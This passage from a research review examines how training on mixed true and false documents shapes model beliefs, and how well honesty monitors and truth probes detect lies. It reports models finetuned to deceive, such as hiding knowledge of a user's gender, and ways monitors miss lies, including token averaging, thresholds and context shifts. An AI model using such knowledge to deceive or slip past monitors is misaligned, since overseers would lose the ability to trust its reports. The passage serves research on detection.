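One further training step barely changed the results, so these shifts aren't just noise from the latest batch of text. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may decide which one wins. They steered the results on an arithmetic test by choosing the training data, but didn't try this with the test of truth.

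As long as a model judges claims by how plausible they sound, it won't notice the error in an article that calls frogs reptiles, and a correct sentence about silver might make it discount the article. If models learn more from documents that pass their checks, the same article could have a different effect depending on when the model reads it. Slocum and colleagues' results loosely fit this idea, since their warnings weakened only the claims that sounded false from the start.

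That remains an inference, because Wen and colleagues tested how checkpoints label claims, not how much they learn from them. Their finetuning tests are more direct evidence that learning can vary in this way. When they trained checkpoints on the distances from an unnamed city to known ones and asked which city it was, the ability to work this out also appeared and disappeared across checkpoints. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), learned source reliability is a similar inference, in which the model uses earlier training text to work out which source best explains later examples. If so, it may also appear and disappear during training. None of Wen and colleagues' tests varied how true and false claims were mixed.

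### How to measure credit inside one document

A source's record of accuracy in other documents can make its false claims more influential. Nobody appears to have tested whether correct sentences also make a false sentence beside them more influential. Ravfogel and colleagues found that reading false statements made a model less sure of the next correct answer, but the failed warnings are a reason not to assume that surrounding sentences affect learning in the same way.

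A direct test would train copies of one model on the same false claim in different surroundings. For the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, the documents might contain:

| Surrounding sentences | Example |
|---|---|
| True | The Pantheon stands in Rome. Paris is the capital of France. |
| False | The Pantheon stands in Athens. Lyon is the capital of France. |
| Unrelated, with nothing to check | Please keep your ticket. The café closes at five. |

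The unrelated sentences provide the baseline:

credit = belief after true surroundings − belief after unrelated surroundings,

discount = belief after unrelated surroundings − belief after false surroundings.

A model might believe a claim less when false statements surround it, and it might believe a false claim more when accurate passages surround it. If neither effect exists, the model learns the claim regardless of whether the surrounding text is true or false. One effect could also exist without the other, and comparing only true with false surroundings would not show which one is present.

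The claim's wording, position and number of repetitions would have to be the same in all three versions. The surrounding sentences shouldn't support or contradict the claim, or the test would measure whether the story is coherent. Researchers would also need many claims, and should rotate them across copies of the model so that each claim appears in every kind of surrounding text in at least one copy's training documents. They should choose claims that the original model rates as false but possible, and add some accurate documents about each one. Otherwise the model might adopt every claim, or none, regardless of the version it was trained on.

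Training on the false sentences around a target claim could also damage the model's general knowledge, which would change its answers for reasons unrelated to trust. The researchers could avoid this by computing the training loss only on the target claim's tokens, so that the other sentences serve only as context.

A model might also learn a false claim faster among true sentences because the claim is more surprising there, even if the model doesn't judge the source at all. A training step raises the score of the next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. A false claim is likely to be less surprising after other false claims. If its probability were 1% after true sentences and 5% after false ones, the steps would differ little (0.99 against 0.95). If those probabilities rose to 40% and 60% later in training, the step after true sentences would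 be one and a half times as large. Recording these probabilities during training would show how much of any difference in learning they explain.

Researchers should measure the result with log-likelihood preference, indirect tasks and probes, since belief can be deep on one measure and shallow on another. They could then add a second stage in which two invented newspapers each publish a new false claim by itself. One newspaper's earlier articles would have contained a single hard-to-check falsehood among true sentences, and the other's would have been full of obvious errors. If the model believed the first newspaper's new claim more, that newspaper's accurate sentences would have made its later falsehoods more believable too.

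## Can honesty monitors still be trusted after such training?

Training on a mix of true and false claims can leave a model with a false belief, or with an accurate belief that its answers contradict. An honesty monitor can reveal the contradiction if the truth direction still represents the same thing after training, but it can't reveal that a belief is false. No published study appears to have tested a monitor on a model trained this way. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers prompted to lie or finetuned for other purposes, without mixing true and false claims within or across documents.

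### From a truth direction to an alarm

To build a simple monitor, developers label statements as true or false and fit a probe to the model's hidden states, which gives a truth direction w. When the model writes an answer of n tokens, the monitor computes

score = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ) / n,

where h₁ is the hidden state of the first token, and so on. It raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, developers run the monitor on ordinary answers that they assume to be honest, and choose a value that flags only a small share of them, often 1%.

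Averaging the score over tokens makes it steadier but can hide a single lie. Suppose a model writes the six-sentence news item about Esterby and lies only in the sentence about the mayor. If all six sentences are equally long, and the lie scores 0.1 while the others score 0.9, the average is 0.77. The whole item then passes a threshold of 0.5, much as a good web page with a false comment on it passes a quality filter. A monitor that scored each sentence separately would catch the lie.

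Results also depend heavily on the threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined the Apollo probe, a well-known monitor that uses a direction separating hidden states recorded under honest and deceptive instructions. The probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

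### How well monitors detect lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the Apollo probe and three other detectors on two kinds of lies. For prompted lies, they gave 31 open models a reason to answer trivia questions wrongly, using only questions that each model could answer correctly. For trained lies, they finetuned 13 models to hide something. One acted on the belief that the user was a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

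The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Another detector checks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
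|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The team fitted each detector afresh to each finetuned model, so outdated probes can't explain the drop. Part of the Apollo probe's problem seems to be its threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means that its scores still ranked a lie and an honest answer in the right order about 75% of the time, but the threshold, which was chosen on ordinary answers, barely separated the two.

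The Apollo probe did almost as badly when the researchers only prompted the original model to hide the user's gender, so finetuning isn't the only cause of its poor performance. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 on that test, so its decline after finetuning is better evidence that finetuning itself makes lies harder to detect.

The fourth detector, a language model that read the finetuned models' written reasoning, did best at 0.82. But the researchers had trained those models on examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They didn't train any model to evade the detectors, and such training could make lies even harder to catch.

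### Four cases

A monitor compares what a model asserts with what it represents as true. For the false claim that the mayor of Esterby ordered the flood gates left open, there are four possible results:

| | The model says the mayor ordered it | The model says the mayor did not |
|---|---|---|
| It represents the claim as true | Honest but wrong: no alarm | Dishonest but accurate: alarm |
| It represents the claim as false | Dishonest and wrong: alarm | Honest and accurate: no alarm |

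Even a perfect honesty monitor would flag one accurate answer here and pass one wrong answer. Both wrong answers came from the models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on false facts.

Some models don't fit the table. Cooney and colleagues note that a model finetuned to call the sky green may have learned only to produce those words, without representing them as true or false, in which case a monitor's reading would have no clear meaning.

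An honesty monitor should pass a false claim that the model believes, so it can't be relied on to check accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a model trained on documents that mix true and false claims makes 1,000 assertions, and a monitor flags 80% of its lies and 2% of its honest assertions.

| Assertions | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| False and believed | 100 | 2 | 98 |
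| False and not believed | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |

The monitor catches 40 of the 50 lies but only 42 of the 150 false claims. Removing the assertions it flags lowers the share that are false from 15% to 11.5%.

If further training on the same false claims turned the 50 lies into beliefs, the model would become more honest and the number of alarms would fall from 59 to 20, which a developer might take as good news. But the model would still make 150 false claims, and 147 of them would raise no alarm.

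The assumed catch rate is also generous. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies. At that accuracy, with false alarms still at 2%, the monitor would catch only 16 of the original 50 lies.

### Directions that cover only some kinds of truth

A probe fitted to one kind of statement may miss lies of another kind. For example, the probes that Ying and colleagues tested missed sycophantic lies. Those probes also failed when the researchers told a model to pretend to be dishonest, which meant that true statements broke the user's expectations. A probe fitted to that situation scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning it usually rated false statements as more honest than true ones.

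Post-training pushed the directions for different kinds of truth further apart. On sycophantic lies, probes fitted to other kinds of truth scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Training on mixed documents might have a similar effect, but nobody has measured this.

Developers could look for such a shift by comparing directions. Ying and colleagues predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would carry over (R² = 0.98) from the similarity

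(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the directions of two probes and Σ describes how the hidden states vary in the test data. The formula is an ordinary cosine that gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Without that weighting, R² was only 0.56.

Other evidence suggests that a truth direction can survive finetuning. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction fitted once to Qwen3-32B and then applied unchanged to 15 finetuned versions, each trained to treat one of four accounts of the world as true. The direction ranked 200 other statements very well, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00. But it would still make a weak alarm, because its median detection rate was only 50% at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, and 76% at one that allowed 5%.

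### Readings that change with the surrounding text

In a mixed document, the sentences before a claim may be true or false, and they can change how a probe reads the claim. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of context in four models. They had each model write a completion that made a statement true and another that made it false, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each statement they computed

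v = h_true − h_false,

the difference between the hidden states for the two completions, and then the angle θ between the v with the passage and the v without it.

If v turns by an angle θ but keeps its length, a probe aligned with the old direction retains a fraction cos θ of the separation between true and false. That is half at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees. Adarsh and colleagues found angles near 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller ones in the middle layers, though never zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned v further than passages that agreed with it. A passage usually also made v longer, which would offset some of the lost separation.

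The problem may be smaller than these angles suggest, because the prompt told the model which side to take and v may partly reflect that instruction. The passages came from sources such as fact-checks and film synopses, and the team didn't vary how many of their sentences were true.

A conversation can reverse a monitor's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed prewritten conversations to Gemma 3 27B. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By then, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones on the factuality direction, and the model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 78% to 0%. Its accuracy on basic science questions was still 95%, and the scores for those answers had barely changed.

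Science-fiction stories shifted the readings much less than conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to the role it is playing rather than changing what it knows. A news article gives the model no role, so false sentences in an article might affect the readings around them less than a conversation would. But the readings shifted more in larger models, and changed little in a 4-billion-parameter model.

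Even a change of format can make a monitor misclassify statements. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted to plain text still ranked statements well in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another, but all the scores shifted together. Developers can correct for this shift by setting the threshold on text in the format where the monitor will be used.

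Researchers could also score each claim alone, outside its document, to remove the influence of neighbouring sentences. This would show what the model usually treats as true, but not what it represented as true when it wrote the claim.

### Truth, plausibility or reliability?

A probe may also have learned something that merely tends to accompany truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests in which truth conflicts with such a property:

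| Property | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes more likely |
| A character's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Obedience | The instructions ask for square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them |

All eight earlier probes examined failed at least one test. The likelihood test is the most relevant to documents, since several false claims in a row can make another false claim more likely to follow.

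*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) more directly addresses the difference between a reliable document and a true claim. In two models, the researchers fitted one probe to tell sound research methods from dubious ones, and another to tell possible statistics from impossible ones. The methods probe also worked on subjects it wasn't fitted on, but the statistics probe did not. The models apparently had a general representation of how credible a method sounds, but not of whether numbers are possible. A monitor that relied on the representation of credibility would miss a single false figure in an otherwise careful article.

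A model can still represent truth and plausibility separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a probe that distinguishes falsehoods people of a past era believed from other falsehoods. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. When a probe confuses truth with plausibility, the cause may therefore be the examples used to fit it, which developers can change.

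### Fitting the probe to mixed passages

As in the toy world, a probe trained on accurate and invented articles could be detecting either truth or reliability, because the two labels always match in those articles.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer always match. Jayabahu fitted a probe only to conversations with allies and applied it to a Gemma model that had learned to deceive every rival. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which looks as if the model represented the truth backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

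The better probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may explain only part of the improvement. The probe may also have detected a stored copy of the bit from the prompt, which wouldn't be evidence of a belief.

Passages that mix true and false claims could separate truth from reliability in the same way. A developer would label each sentence as true or false, and include false sentences from careful articles and true sentences from careless ones. A probe that tracked only the document's reliability would then do badly on its training data. Nobody appears to have tried this.

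More varied training data alone doesn't guarantee a better monitor. Ying and colleagues warn that even a probe fitted to many kinds of truth may miss new kinds of deception. When Cooney and colleagues gave the Apollo probe more varied training data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Von Klinski and colleagues chose additional data to fix a known weakness. They fitted a probe to simple facts together with answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three of their tests.

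Better data can't make an honesty monitor detect dishonesty in a claim that the model believes. If developers label an implanted claim false and refit the probe, the probe may learn to recognise that claim, but it would be detecting what the developers labelled false, not dishonesty by the model.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has kept the earlier version of a model can look for what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and computed the average difference

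δ = h_after − h_before

for each of the first five tokens. They then converted δ into words, and also added it to the finetuned model's hidden states to see what the model would write. With a model finetuned on false claims about baking, the words included "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with cooking.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask each version five questions. The agent identified the broad topic of the training for 91% of 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to δ identified the topic for 39%. The agent with access to δ had more trouble with specific details, and scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

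How well the method works depends on how concentrated the new data is. Minder and colleagues suspect that δ appears because all the training texts share a topic, so they added ordinary web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents and trained three small models on the mixture. Even one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. This experiment combined false documents with ordinary ones, so it tested mixing across documents rather than within them.

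The models also learned the false claims less well as the share of web pages grew, though for two of the three the loss was small. Slocum and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of text equally, and a much larger model still learned most of their claims. A false belief can probably remain after the trace of the documents that caused it is gone. In web data, where false claims about one subject may make up one token in 100,000, δ is unlikely to reveal anything. Minder and colleagues found that even broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

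A more targeted comparison would apply a truth probe to the same claims before and after training and identify those whose readings reversed. The developer should use the same probe both times without refitting it, because refitting can change the results even when the model's weights stay the same. Jayabahu tested a single Llama model with 14 differently worded prompts. When he fitted a new probe for each prompt, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one fixed probe, it stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

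A reversed reading shows that training changed how the model represents a claim, but not whether the change was for the worse. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a correct update that contradicts its earlier knowledge from a falsehood. The comparison also misses claims the model had no earlier belief about, such as what happened in a small town like Esterby.

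### Checking the claims themselves

When a model believes a false claim, only checking it against outside evidence can show that it is false. Alber and colleagues check claims against a medical knowledge graph, but this method covers only medicine. A model that searches the web can check a wider range of claims.

*Just the Facts* (2026) used such a model to rate the conspiracy beliefs of 1,290 people. The model labelled 70.2% of the beliefs false or mostly false and 19.1% mixed or partly true, but these percentages don't measure how often its labels were correct. The study prompted the model to judge the central claim of each belief, not its background premises. The same instruction would suit mixed documents, where accurate background can make a false claim seem more credible than it is.

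Some evidence favours checking claims one at a time. In an example from *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised an impossible confidence interval when asked to review the statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also noticed the problem while combining four sources, but still endorsed the source containing it. Since both the models and the instructions differed, the example doesn't prove that combining sources caused the error. But the performance of the study's probes also fell to chance level when the models had several sources to combine.

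In the hypothetical case of 1,000 assertions, 941 passed the honesty monitor and 108 of those were false. If an outside check caught 75% of the false ones and wrongly rejected 5% of the true ones (about 42), 27 false claims would remain among about 818 assertions, or 3.3%. Using both tools would also help a developer find the cause of an error, because a false claim is more likely to be a lie if the honesty monitor flags it and a mistaken belief if it doesn't.

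An outside check can be no more reliable than the evidence it finds. To correct the claim about the mayor of Esterby, the check would have to find the control-room log and give it more weight than thirty websites that copied the accusation.
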